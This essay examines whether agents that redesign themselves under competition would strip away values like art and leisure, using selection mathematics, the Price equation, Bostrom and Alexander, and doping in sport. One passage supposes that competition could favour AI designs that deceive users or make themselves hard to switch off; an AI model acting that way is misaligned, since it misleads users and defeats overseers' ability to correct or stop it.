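# Deliberate self-optimization under competition and the survival of values that do not pay

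## Slack, fitness and values that do not pay

Competition between animals, firms or states favours whatever lasts and multiplies, but imperfectly. Luck decides many contests, slow processes have not had time to finish, competitors often don't know which of their own habits put them at a disadvantage, and good years leave a surplus that nobody has to fight over. Leisure, art, play and perhaps conscious experience may owe part of their survival to these imperfections. In deliberate self-optimization, an agent changes its own abilities, motives or goals in order to compete better. Some writers worry that agents who became good at this would find and remove every trait that makes them less competitive, including much of what people care about.

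The blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) brought the worry to a wide audience. Alexander uses Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, as a name for competition that forces everyone in it to give up something they love. He drew on the economist Robin Hanson's description of an economy of copied human minds and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's descriptions of futures full of productive activity with nobody conscious left to enjoy it. The argument's main concepts come from evolutionary biology.

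### How a small advantage grows

Fitness is the expected rate at which a type of agent persists, multiplies or gains resources, relative to its rivals. Because the rate is an expected one, a badly run firm can have a lucky decade without being fit. The definition does not involve health, happiness or goodness. *Population Genetics Meets Ecology*, a guide to simulating evolution, treats leaving more offspring and dying less often as two routes to the same rise in fitness, although they have different effects on how crowded the population becomes. For a firm, the equivalents would be opening more branches and going bankrupt less often.

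Selection is the tendency of fitter types to become more common. The selection coefficient, s, measures its strength as the proportional difference in growth per generation between two types. If s = 0.01, the fitter type leaves 101 descendants for every 100 that its rival leaves. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane introduced the measure, according to *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug*.

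Let r be the number of the advantaged type divided by the number of its rival. Each generation multiplies that ratio by 1 + s, so after t generations

r(t) = r0(1 + s)^t

where r0 is the starting ratio. This is compound interest. A paper on Latin American genomes, *Disentangling Signatures of Selection Before and After European Colonization in Latin Americans*, sets out the genetic version, in which each copy of a gene variant multiplies fitness by 1 + s. Selection of strength s1 in one generation and s2 in the next then has a combined strength of s1 + s2 + s1s2, and the last term is the interest on the interest. For organisms that grow continuously, such as microbes in a flask, *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* gives s as the plain difference between the two growth rates, provided that the types don't affect each other and crowding doesn't change the gap. For small s the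 two versions come to nearly the same thing.

A type that starts as one in a million and has a 1% advantage per generation becomes as common as its rival after t generations, where 1.01^t = 1,000,000. This gives t = ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.01) = 13.816/0.00995, or about 1,390 generations. Another 1,390 generations reduce the rival to one in a million. With a 10% advantage, the new type becomes as common as its rival in about 145 generations, and if its ratio to the rival doubles every generation, it takes about 20.

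In theory, then, any advantage eventually wins, however small, but it can take a very long time. If a human generation lasts 25 years, 1,390 generations take almost 35,000 years, several times the age of farming. In the roughly 400 generations since farming began, a steady 1% advantage would have multiplied a type's ratio to its rival by only about 54. A custom that lowers its followers' fitness by 1% could have done so since farming began and still exist today. Customs also spread by imitation, which can be far quicker than descent. But the formula measures time in generations, so something that copied itself once a day would go through 1,390 of them in under four years.

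The formula also leaves out chance. In any finite population, some individuals leave many descendants and others none for reasons unrelated to their type. Biologists call the resulting random change in numbers drift, and as a rule of thumb it outweighs selection when s is below about one divided by the population size. Small differences may also have little effect because conditions can change before they add up. A 1% advantage raises the ratio between two types by only about 64% over fifty generations. When food is plentiful, an animal that wastes 1% of it may have as many surviving young as one that wastes none.

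### The three-part eye

Slack is the room that competition leaves for traits or activities that do not help an agent survive, grow or multiply. The best-known illustration is in Alexander's *Studies On Slack* (2020), which takes the term from another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz.

He imagines a planet of eyeless animals. An eye there has three parts, which must evolve in order, and each part depends on its own series of rare mutations. Each part also costs the animal 1% more food. Only the complete eye is of any use, but it is of enormous use. (Real eyes are different: as Alexander notes, biologists think that each step on Earth brought its own benefit.)

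Now suppose competition is perfect, so that the fittest animal always survives and the least fit always dies. An animal born with the first eye part is slightly worse off than its blind neighbours, so it dies, as does every later animal born with that part, and eyes never evolve. If competition is weaker, the line with the first part may survive long enough for the second to appear, and then the third. Suppose that needing 1% more food means growing 1% slower. The handicapped line then takes about 69 generations to lose half its numbers relative to everyone else, which leaves some time for the next part to appear. Alexander suggests several things that could weaken competition: disasters that leave empty land to recolonize, an occasional windfall of food, or small islands on which a variant can take over by chance.

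He compares the situation to water in a puddle beside a deep pit. The water would end up far lower if it could first climb the little ridge between them, but it cannot flow uphill. Perfect competition traps a species in the same way. A total absence of competition also fails, because a few animals might drift into having eyes but the eyes would never spread.

Alexander's *Studies On Slack* is mainly about things that are a disadvantage now and an advantage later, and so about slack as a help to winning. The self-optimization argument concerns non-fitness values, which an agent holds for their own sake and which reduce its fitness or add nothing to it. An animal that uses 1% of its food on singing is, for now, at the same disadvantage as one that uses it to grow the first part of an eye, but the singing may never become an advantage. Slack allows both to persist, along with parasites and bad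 habits.

A reader's comment beneath the essay fairly objects that the parable treats evolution as moving along a single line from no eye to a whole eye. At every step evolution has hundreds of thousands of possible directions, and nearly all of them lead to junk. The commenter argues that without pressure towards eyes, no amount of slack would ever produce one, and that the small benefits of real half-built eyes mattered because they biased the search in the right direction. This seems right to me as biology, and it carries over to values. Slack permits art, but whether agents with time to spare make any depends on what they already want.

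### What holds back a race to the bottom

*Meditations on Moloch* starts from the opposite case, in which slack runs out. In its example, some rats land on an island full of food, where they live at ease and make art. Their numbers grow until the island can feed no more. One sect then gives up art to spend more time foraging, and slightly fewer of its members die each generation. After a while no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it goes extinct. Alexander generalizes that wherever agents compete for one thing, they may get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing something else. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest must do the same or disappear. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but without what they sacrificed.

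Alexander gives four reasons why art still exists. The first is that there are sometimes excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first creatures to find it feast for a while, until faster breeders arrive and eat the rest. He thinks humanity is living through a similar period of plenty now, because wealth has grown faster than population.

There are also physical limits. A slave owner who withholds food and sleep gets less work out of his slaves, so the most profitable level of cruelty is below the worst he could inflict. A sect that wants as many children as possible still has to wait nine months for each one.

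Competition can also happen to serve people, which Alexander calls "utility maximization". A coffee plantation has to sell coffee that people like and offer jobs that workers will take. He considers this protection fragile. If a pesticide raises the yield but sickens customers who don't know about it, the plantation has a reason to use it. If a robot can pick the beans, the plantation no longer has to offer jobs that workers want.

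The remaining restraint is coordination, by which he means enforceable agreements. Governments enforce them with laws and police, and students by shunning cheaters.

These restraints protect values in different ways, and only excess resources are slack in the strict sense. Rest gives a competitive advantage as long as bodies need it, because rested workers produce more. Good coffee also gives an advantage. Coordination changes which options are advantageous by penalizing the ruthless one. An agent that could redesign itself would therefore threaten each restraint in a different way. For example, it could remove its own need for rest, which would end the protection that tiredness gave but leave surplus and law unaffected.

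Alexander expects technology to weaken the restraints in general, though he grants that it may also help people to coordinate. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* calls him too pessimistic because he seems to assume that everyone is 100% selfish, and argues that niceness can win if people are only 95% selfish. That may well be true of people as they are, but self-optimization lets agents change their motives. The reply needs some further reason why competitors would not remove the unselfish 5%.

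### The question, and three claims inside it

Alexander lists art, music, philosophy, science and love among the things that slack allows, with consciousness as the last to go. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Armstrong (2014), *Moloch*, a response to Alexander's essay, proposed a more general way to identify what might be lost. Organisms evolve costly adaptations to constraints and lose them when the constraints disappear. If the Arctic warmed, for example, polar bears would lose their thick fur or be replaced by animals that never had it. Sotala suspects that some basic features of human nature are also adaptations to constraints, ones that technology could remove. People may be separate individuals only because brains cannot link up directly, and conscious thought may exist only to handle cases where habit fails.

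These values are only candidates. Science clearly gives at least some competitive advantage, and parents who love their children tend to raise more of them. We have to check case by case whether a given value depends on slack at all.

Agents that can find and remove their own inefficiencies may end up with less slack. *Another look at slack*, which defends Mowshowitz's definition of slack as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour, explains why. An agent gains slack when a constraint goes away, or when it has resources that cushion the constraint or options for working around it. But slack depends on how all the constraints interact, and one tight constraint can use up everything the others leave. Removing a constraint can even reduce slack, because agents can then compete by giving up something they had kept, and soon must. The inability to edit one's own motives looks like a constraint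 of this kind. If a worker and her rivals cannot stop wanting their weekends, none of them can compete by removing that want.

People who answer yes to the question usually rely on three claims at once, and it helps to pull them apart.

One claim is that an agent can redesign itself. To do this, it would have to work out how much a trait disadvantages it, and then change the trait without breaking something else it needs. Even a very capable mind can be bad at this.

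Another claim is that agents would use the power to redesign themselves. They might refuse, agree on a ban and enforce it, or decide the gain is too small. Refusing puts them at a disadvantage to rivals, but how much this harms them depends on s and on how much surplus there is to absorb the loss. Evidence that competitors take every available advantage is relevant to this claim, but not to whether deep redesign is feasible.

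The last claim is that redesign would remove what we value. In the thread under his post, Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that optimization need not destroy everything people care about. A commenter called Dagon replied that under intense competition it must, since any resources an entity spends on something other than fitness make it more likely to lose. Armstrong gave the counterexample of a political party whose best strategy is 80% fluff and 20% substance, and argued that harder competition would make such parties settle on 20% substance more reliably. Another commenter, satt, doubted that humanity as a whole could count on such a lucky optimum, since its rivals might include ruthless societies or even aliens.

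Dagon's point is nearly a tautology if "intense" means that no slack remains. Armstrong's point is compatible with it and concerns where the optimum lies. An agent that optimizes itself perfectly will keep curiosity or affection if it makes the agent better at what it does, but if the trait only uses up resources, the agent's rivals have a reason to drop theirs.

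## How deliberate redesign differs from blind variation

Mutation is blind variation because new variants arise whether or not they will help, while in deliberate redesign somebody chooses a variant because they predict that it will help. Rivals may all keep a trait that reduces their fitness long after they have a reason to drop it, and selection alone can take more than a thousand generations to remove one that reduces fitness by 1%. With either kind of change, a variant has to arise, pass some kind of test, persist and spread, and a competitor with foresight can speed up every one of these steps.

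### The cycle of change

Even a useful mutation usually dies out, because it starts in a single individual that may be eaten or never find a mate. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, puts a helpful mutation's chance of eventually taking over a population at roughly twice its advantage, so a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and is otherwise lost to accident. An agent that designs an improvement can install it in a thousand copies at once, and if an accident destroys them all, the agent still knows what it was trying to do and can try again.

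Blind variation also has trouble with changes that only work together. If each of three mutations occurs independently in one birth in a million, all three occur in the same birth about once in 10^18 births. This is why the imaginary animals with the three-part eye had to survive two useless stages. A designer can plan all the parts and install them at once. Yudkowsky thinks such planning explains most of what looks well designed about companies. Specifying a complex feature of a firm may take hundreds of bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. People supply nearly all of those bits when they plan the feature, and the firm's later survival or bankruptcy adds only a handful.

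Changing several parts at once can also remove a protection that valued activities now have. Suppose a courier firm's riders stop at noon for an hour of chess and swap news about closed roads while they play. If the firm only abolished the game, it might do worse and bring it back. A planner who understood this could abolish the game and set up a radio channel for road news at the same time.

An animal tests a mutation by living with it and may die if the mutation is bad, whereas a designer can test a change on a model or a copy and throw away the failures. Running many trials also makes small effects detectable. Suppose that dropping a habit would raise an agent's yearly returns by 1%, while luck typically moves those returns by 10% in either direction. An agent that compared one year with the next would learn almost nothing. It would need about 800 year-long trials with the habit and 800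 without it to distinguish the effect from luck at two standard errors. A software agent that could run 1,600 copies of itself could finish these trials in one year, although they would only reveal problems that appeared within that year.

Next, the change has to persist. By Yudkowsky's figures, DNA passes from parent to offspring with about one error per hundred million bases, so a slight improvement can last long enough for later improvements to build on it. Companies are copied far less faithfully, and a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely, partly because the chief executive cannot be duplicated. If the resemblance has almost disappeared after four generations of spin-offs, the effects of selection can accumulate over no more than about four generations. An agent that keeps good records of its own design avoids this problem and can also return to the old version if the new one falls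 short.

The biggest difference may be in how improvements spread. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread because its carriers have to out-multiply everyone else. A competitor that recognizes a rival's improvement can adopt it. Readers of the post disagreed about how often this happens. One wrote that other firms are likely to copy a successful idea. Another replied that the statistician W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted statistical quality control to American manufacturers from the 1930s to the mid-1980s, but that few companies had taken it up. The first reader then changed "likely" to "conceivably". To adopt a rival's method, managers need access to it, but they also have to notice that it works, understand why, and be willing to change.

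Copying rivals also changes how competition affects the losers. If animals that make art lose out to animals that don't, their numbers fall, but the remaining ones still make art. Artists that copy their rivals instead survive, but they all stop making art.

### Measuring the two effects

The Price equation separates change caused by selection from change caused by agents altering what they pass on. George Price, who devised it, had been a chemist on the Manhattan Project and a science journalist before he took up evolutionary theory. For any measurable trait z,

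change in mean z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here w is an agent's fitness, the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness. Δz is the change in the trait from an agent to its successors. An agent that survives and changes its ways counts as its own successor. E is the average over the original agents. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to be fitter and negative when they tend to be less fit.

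An agent with trait value z and fitness w has w successors, each with trait value z + Δz. The new mean is therefore E(w(z + Δz))/w̄, which splits into E(wz)/w̄ and E(w·Δz)/w̄. Since Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − w̄z̄, subtracting the old mean, z̄, gives the equation above.

The covariance part, called the selection term, measures how far the mean moves because some types leave more successors than others. The other part, the transmission term, measures how far it moves because successors differ from the agents they came from. The biologist Andy Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself. It divides up a change once we know, or assume, who left how many successors and what they were like. He also shows that the selection term equals the slope of fitness against the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance, so if every agent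 has the same amount of the trait, selection on it is zero, however much the trait lowers fitness.

For genes, the transmission term is usually about zero, because DNA copies itself faithfully and mutations are random with respect to usefulness. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, the behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle (2020) argues that we cannot assume this for culture. People's biases, memory lapses and deliberate strategies change what they pass on in consistent directions.

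Suppose half of a population spends 10% of its resources on non-fitness pursuits and the other half spends 2%. Let fitness be 1 minus that share, which gives 0.90 and 0.98. The mean share is 6% and the mean fitness is 0.94. Each group's share differs from the mean by 0.04, and its fitness differs from the mean by 0.04 in the opposite direction, so the covariance is −0.0016. Dividing by the mean fitness gives a selection term of about −0.0017, so selection lowers the mean share from 6% to about 5.83% in one generation.

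Now suppose the 10% group competes at its old share but passes on only half of it, so that its successors spend 5%. The transmission term is 0.5 × 0.90 × (−0.05) / 0.94, or about −0.024, which is about fourteen times the effect of selection. The mean share falls to 3.4% in one generation, whereas selection alone would have taken about eighteen.

| What the agents do | Selection term | Transmission term | New mean share |
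|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | −0.0017 | 0 | 5.8% |
| The 10% group halves its share | −0.0017 | −0.0239 | 3.4% |
| The 2% group raises its share to 2.33% | −0.0017 | +0.0017 | 6.0% |

The factor of fourteen depends on the size of the cut we assume, but even if the 10% group trimmed its share only to 9.5%, the transmission term would be −0.0024, which is still larger in magnitude than the selection term. A deliberate cut also weakens later selection by making the two groups more alike. Once they spend 5% and 2%, selection lowers the mean by only about 0.0002 in the next generation.

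The last row of the table shows that directed change can just as easily protect a value. If the leaner group chose to raise its share for music from 2% to 2.33%, that would cancel the whole effect of selection for a generation. Nettle simulated a similar conflict over 20 generations in a population of 1,000 singers, each of whom learned from five singers in the generation before. In one version, singers of complicated songs had more prestige and attracted more pupils, so selection favoured complexity. But the pupils forgot the surprising passages and filled the gaps with something more obvious, so songs became steadily simpler. The singers overpowered selection by forgetting, and agents who change themselves on purpose could do the same in whichever direction they wanted.

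### Giving things up in advance

So far the example gives no reason for the 10% group to halve its share. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, suggests that such a group might foresee its own defeat. He calls agents eudaemonic if they keep consciousness and activities enjoyed for their own sake, and he considers a power, such as a state, that protects them even though this reduces its output. More single-minded powers would outgrow it, and it would eventually have to drop the policy or become marginal. If it could foresee this, it might cut back on the valued activities before being overtaken. Changes that would take evolution a very long time could then happen at once.

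This can happen without any agent losing a contest. If every agent spent 6% on music and then cut that to 3% out of the same fear, the mean would halve in one generation while the selection term stayed at zero. The fear could even be mistaken. A power that overestimated its rivals or misjudged what its concerts cost might give up music that had never put it at a real disadvantage.

Agents' reason to cut back also depends on what losing would mean for them. Bostrom distinguishes two senses of being "outcompeted". Eudaemonic agents might run out of resources and go extinct, or they might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking. He regards the milder outcome as a disaster too, because their rivals would use up resources that could have gone to something more worthwhile. He also doubts that the shrinking minority could stop those rivals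 from taking its property. But people who expect to keep their homes and incomes, and merely to matter less, have a much weaker reason to give up music in advance than people who expect to starve.

Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top and no outside rivals, could reliably protect such activities. It cannot fall behind a competitor, so it has no reason to cut back on them early.

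### Spiegelman's monster

Agents can also use technology to remove physical limits that have so far restricted everyone. Kaj Sotala illustrates the danger in *Technology will destroy human nature* with a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or do anything else except reproduce. The strands that copied themselves fastest took over, and everything that slowed them down disappeared. The result, known as Spiegelman's monster, had a genome that shrank from 4,500 bases to 220 after 74 generations.

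Sotala thinks the same could happen to people. Technology might let them link brains directly, edit their desires, copy the best workers, or hand over more and more of their thinking to nonconscious programs. Each would remove a limit that helps make the present human mind competitive. Some people would then be tempted to strip out whatever had become unnecessary, and they would outcompete the rest. Sotala doubts that a singleton would prevent this, and expects humanity to vanish eventually.

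The monster is a vivid illustration but weak evidence about people. The experimenter supplied everything the RNA needed, so the strands competed only on copying speed. One reader of the essay compared the monster to Tierra, a computer world of self-copying programs that also shrank, and added that no value could be lost there because the programs had nothing to do but reproduce. Another pointed out that human development has so far gone in the opposite direction. Agents that have to trade, plan and repair things need far more machinery than a strand of RNA in a dish.

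Sotala's list also mixes two dangers. He worries that people who can edit their desires will make themselves permanently content and do almost nothing else. That is a real temptation, but selection would work against it because such people would be easy to outcompete. The other changes on the list are more worrying under competition because the people who made them would get more done.

### How much selection remains

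Natural selection can act on designs even when people plan them. It operates wherever the members of a population differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions multiply faster than others. AI systems can meet all of these conditions. Developers make different versions for different uses, build new ones out of old ones, and abandon those that few customers want. Developers choose which versions to keep, but they do so under competitive pressure. A company that preferred a safer design that sold badly might not survive, so the designs that last would tend to be the most competitive ones, whether or not any designer would have picked them freely. These could include designs that deceive their users or make themselves hard to switch off.

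This argument shows that some selection will continue, but not how strong it will be. Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty when Perry Metzger claimed that there is selection pressure wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics, asking how much pressure there is. Incompetent firms go bankrupt, just as short-lived stars are missing from the night sky, but a star's long life doesn't make later stars live longer. For selection to build anything complex, agents have to differ substantially in their traits and their rates of reproduction. The link between the two has to persist, copying has to be accurate over long periods, and newly born agents have to make up a large part of the population again and again.

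Scarcity can even stop the process. Self-copying machines that doubled in number each generation would use up Earth's atoms in fewer than 170 generations, even if each machine were a single atom. After that, no new machine could appear until an old one broke. Yudkowsky imagines tiny diamond machines that consume the planet and are so durable that less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died.

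These requirements apply to building complex new features, but losing a value, such as leisure, may be much simpler. A commenter under the post gives the example of a self-copying machine with a circuit that stops it from multiplying. If the circuit fails in one machine and its descendants inherit the fault, they will spread explosively after a single change. The commenter adds that an initially very rare type of space colonizer could dominate the frontier in the same way, without becoming any more complex.

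### Copies that never change

Designers can, however, make random change very rare. Yudkowsky describes a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, to encrypt the instructions that a self-copying machine passes on. Changing a single bit would scramble the whole decrypted text, so a copying error would produce a dead machine rather than a slightly different one. Some errors might still bypass the encryption, such as a faulty robot arm building another arm with the same fault, but they would rarely bring much advantage. In Yudkowsky's example, a fault shortens a machine's copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, a selection coefficient of one in a hundred million. A variant with that advantage that started as one in a million machines would need about 1.4 billion generations to become as common as the original.

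Bostrom agrees that advanced agents could prevent mutations in this narrow sense. Emulations (software copies of particular human brains) could check each new copy against the original several times before running it. Agents that valued art could then keep valuing it for as long as they made exact copies. Biological parents have never been able to pass on their values so reliably.

However, exact copying doesn't protect those agents from existing rival types, whose traits are also copied exactly. In the example with two groups, exact copying makes the transmission term zero but leaves the selection term unchanged. The 10% group shrinks relative to the other in every generation, and the mean share falls towards 2%. It can't fall below 2%, because nobody spends less and no new type can appear. The lower limit is the share spent on music by whichever existing type spends least, which may be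 zero.

Bostrom makes the same objection. He assumes that some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure if this increased their fitness. Their descendants would eventually dominate, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the starting population.

Bostrom also argues that new types would arise even if every copy were perfect. An emulation that began identical to its original would still learn, mature and pick up ideas from others. Agents might give themselves new abilities, or combine mental modules from different minds, with results nobody could fully predict. Any of these processes could turn a eudaemonic agent into one that cares only about competing. To keep the eudaemonic population steady, at least as many agents would have to change in the other direction. Preventing every such change might require banning experiment,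 enhancement and social reorganization, which Bostrom finds undesirable in itself, so he gives preventing mutants only a supporting role.

He does suggest one way to reduce the drift, which he calls a safety pact. Before changing itself, an agent gives others it trusts the power to undo the change if they think its earlier self would have disapproved. An emulation could appoint a copy of itself to do this. This would help most with sudden changes, since a copy from last week should notice if its original has lost interest in its friends. But the overseer needs time to understand a mind that may now be very different from its own. Rivals who skipped the check could adopt new designs sooner, so competition would also push agents to guard their values less carefully.

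### Which kinds of slack survive foresight

Chance now protects values that put agents at a competitive disadvantage, partly because improvements are rare and most die out early. Foresight removes much of that protection, since a designer doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation and can reinstall an improvement that an accident destroyed. Luck will still affect the competition itself, because storms and bad markets will ruin some efficient agents and spare some wasteful ones.

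The protection that values get from slow selection is even more vulnerable to deliberate redesign. Selection may not eliminate a custom with a 1% disadvantage even over the whole history of farming, but agents that measured the disadvantage and wanted to avoid it might drop the custom at their next annual review.

Surplus is different because it can sustain a value even when agents know how much that value slows their growth. Suppose that resources are plentiful enough to multiply both groups' numbers by a further 1.2 in each generation. The group that devotes 10% to non-fitness pursuits then grows by 8% per generation, and the group that devotes 2% grows by almost 18%. The slower group can knowingly fall behind for as long as the surplus lasts. Bostrom expects it to end quickly if emulations can reproduce freely, since their population might double in days or less, faster than any economy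 could grow. Rapid copying would then use up the surplus even if no agent had foresight.

Ignorance also still limits deliberate redesign, because an agent cannot aim at an improvement it cannot recognize. American managers had decades to adopt better quality control, and most did not. Trials on copies would reduce this ignorance unevenly. They would soon show how an hour of chess at noon affects an agent's ability to compete, but it could take decades of trials to measure the effect of a long friendship or a childhood full of play.

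## Enhancement races in sport, work and science

People already change themselves to compete. They can take drugs, work longer hours and cut corners, though they can't test a change on copies of themselves or edit their motives. Many compete in these ways while wishing that nobody did, and a simple game shows why.

### The doping game

Two evenly matched runners compete for a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning if both dope or if neither does, but a runner who dopes alone wins 80% of the time. Doping costs 20, counting both the price of the drugs and the damage to health. One runner's average winnings, after that cost, depend on what both of them do:

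| | Rival stays clean | Rival dopes |
|---|---|---|
| Runner stays clean | 50 | 20 |
| Runner dopes | 60 | 30 |

Whatever the rival does, doping brings in 10 more than staying clean, so both runners dope and each ends up with 30, instead of the 50 each would have had if both had stayed clean. Their chances of winning are still even, but they have spent 40 between them. Promising each other to stay clean doesn't help, because whoever breaks the promise gains 10. A rule that bound them both would be worth 20 to each runner. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

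Doping always raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points in this game, so it is worth it whenever 30% of the prize exceeds the harm from the drug. With a prize below about 67, neither runner would dope. A safer drug, with a harm of only 5, would tempt the runners more but leave each only 5 worse off. If the harm were 35, neither would take it. The runners do worst when the harm is just under 30, because both would still dope and each would end up with little more than 20.

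A runner whose conscience also reduces the value of doping by another 15 will stay clean, but will then beat a doping rival only one time in five. If sponsors drop runners who lose, the share of runners who mind doping less will slowly grow, even if no individual runner's attitude changes.

If tests catch a doper with probability p, and anyone caught forfeits the prize to a rival who passed, doping against a clean rival brings in 80(1 − p) − 20. This falls below the 50 expected from staying clean once p is above 12.5%. Against a rival who also dopes and may also fail a test, the threshold is slightly lower, at about 11.7%. So tests that caught one doper in eight would be enough to keep both runners clean, with no further punishment. If tests caught only 2% of dopers, deterring them would take an extra penalty of about 420, more than four times the prize. A young champion can lose that much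 from a long ban, but somebody who planned to retire the next year would lose much less.

### How many athletes dope

Each year the World Anti-Doping Agency oversees tests on several hundred thousand samples, and 1–2% come back positive. Tests probably miss many of the newest methods, so researchers have also asked athletes directly, in ways that let them confess safely. The best-known attempt, *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018), surveyed 2,167 athletes in 2011 at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar.

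Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If it fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise the athlete said whether they had knowingly used a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only a yes or no and couldn't tell which question it answered.

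They could still work out the overall doping rate. Suppose 1,000 athletes take part and 460 say yes. About 330 of them get the birthday question, and about half of those, 165, say yes. The other 295 yeses must come from the roughly 670 who got the doping question, which puts the doping rate at 44%.

The estimated doping rates were 43.6% in Daegu and 57.1% in Doha, give or take four or five percentage points. After allowing for athletes who might have ignored the instructions or answered at random, the researchers concluded that the true rates were at least 30% and 45%. According to the University of Tübingen, biological tests at the same events were positive in 0.5% and 3.6% of cases.

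*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) challenged these estimates with a second survey from the same two events. The survey gave athletes five statements, four about a birthday and one about doping, and asked only how many were true. Each birthday statement had an even chance of being true, so the average should be two if nobody had doped, and any excess would come from doping. The average was 1.80 in Daegu and 1.95 in Doha, which taken literally implies a negative doping rate at both events.

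Some athletes had evidently reported too few true statements. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that a share of them had deliberately picked a low answer, and so estimated doping at 21.2% in Daegu and 10.6% in Doha. They noted that most other surveys of this kind in elite sport had found rates between 0 and 25%.

Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that athletes had to keep the count in their heads and might have lost track. If athletes had some chance of missing each true statement, the same answers implied that at least 36.7% had doped in Daegu and 39.9% in Doha. They also checked the method against a separate question in the Doha counting survey about vitamins and other dietary supplements. The method that gave 10.6% for doping gave 8.6% for supplements, while other studies put supplement use among elite athletes at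 around 70%.

The supplement figure is hard to explain away, and it suggests that the lower doping estimates are too low. But 57.1% may still be wrong, because athletes at regional events may have had different habits from those in other surveys, and there is no independent count to compare it with. The figures are also 15 years old. If the athletes who gave samples were typical, a positive rate of 0.5% in Daegu means that a single test caught about 1% to 2% of that year's dopers, far below the one in eight that the game requires on either estimate. In Doha a test caught about 6% of dopers on the higher estimate and 34% on the lower one, so whether it met the threshold depends on which estimate is right. These are rough figures, because testers may sample one athlete several times a year, and somebody who doped in the winter may have nothing left in their blood by August.

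Even on the highest estimates, more than half of the athletes in Daegu and over 40% in Doha had not doped in the past year, whereas in the simple game everyone dopes. Presumably some competed in events where drugs help less, some feared a ban, and some thought doping was wrong. A later survey of American athletes, *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, found no more doping in sports that officials class as high-risk than in the others. It suggests that this may be because testers watch the high-risk sports more closely, although athletes may also have under-reported their doping.

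### A secret programme and an open one

In the game, the runner who decides to dope also suffers the consequences, but in East Germany the state made the decision for its athletes. From the 1970s until the country collapsed, officials ran a secret programme that gave anabolic steroids to thousands of athletes, including girls in their early teens, many of whom believed the pills were vitamins. The biologist Werner Franke and the former discus thrower Brigitte Berendonk later recovered many of the programme's records. Women who had taken the drugs described deepened voices, body hair, liver damage and gynaecological illness. In 2000 a Berlin court convicted the former head of East German sport and a senior sports doctor of being accessories to bodily harm.

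The programme won many medals, and the officials who wanted them did not have to take the pills. For these officials, the cost in the game drops from 20 to nearly nothing, so even a drug with a tiny benefit is worth using. The founders of the Enhanced Games say they have removed the secrecy and the coercion, which would be an improvement. The Games took place in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026 and allowed drugs that mainstream sport bans. First place in each event paid $250,000, and a time or lift better than the world record could earn a bonus of $1 million.

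*Enhanced Games enden mit nur einem neuen Weltrekord* (Oetiker, 2026) reports that, according to the organisers, 38 of the 42 competitors had taken substances such as testosterone, growth hormone or EPO, which helps the blood carry oxygen. The athletes had access to these substances for eight weeks under medical supervision. *Enhanced Games 2026* (Mata, 2026) compares the results with the world records, and some of these comparisons appear below.

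| Event | Winning result | World record | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's 50 m freestyle | 20.81 s | 20.88 s | 0.3% faster |
| Men's 50 m butterfly | 22.32 s | 22.27 s | 0.2% slower |
| Women's 50 m freestyle | 24.09 s | 23.61 s | 2.0% slower |
| Men's 50 m breaststroke | 26.55 s | 25.95 s | 2.3% slower |
| Men's 50 m backstroke | 24.21 s | 23.55 s | 2.8% slower |
| Men's 100 m sprint | 9.97 s | 9.58 s | 4.1% slower |
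| Women's 100 m sprint | 11.25 s | 10.49 s | 7.2% slower |
| Men's deadlift | 475 kg | 510 kg | 6.9% lighter |

Only the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev beat a record, by seven hundredths of a second. The event allowed slick swimsuits that are banned elsewhere, which may account for some of that margin. Ta Nea's *Enhanced Games* (2026) reports that he had already swum 20.89 seconds in a special attempt in 2025 and collected a first million for it. Two months before the Las Vegas event, the Australian Cameron McEvoy swam 20.88 in an ordinary sanctioned competition.

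The winners of both sprints and Hunter Armstrong, who won the backstroke, said they had taken no drugs. Fred Kerley won the men's sprint in a time that would have put him last in the Paris Olympic final. If the winners and the organisers were telling the truth, at least four of his five opponents had taken drugs.

These results don't show that the drugs are ineffective, because there was no comparison group, most of the fields were small, and many competitors were past their prime. *After the enhanced games*, a paper on how sport should govern enhancement, warns against drawing that conclusion and notes that steroids have increased muscle and strength in trials. Outlook India's *Enhanced Games 2026* (2026) reported 14 personal bests by 12 athletes, all of them swimmers or weightlifters, but the company supplied that number and later raised it to 21. The results suggest that eight weeks of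 drugs helped some people a little, and that differences in talent and training had much larger effects.

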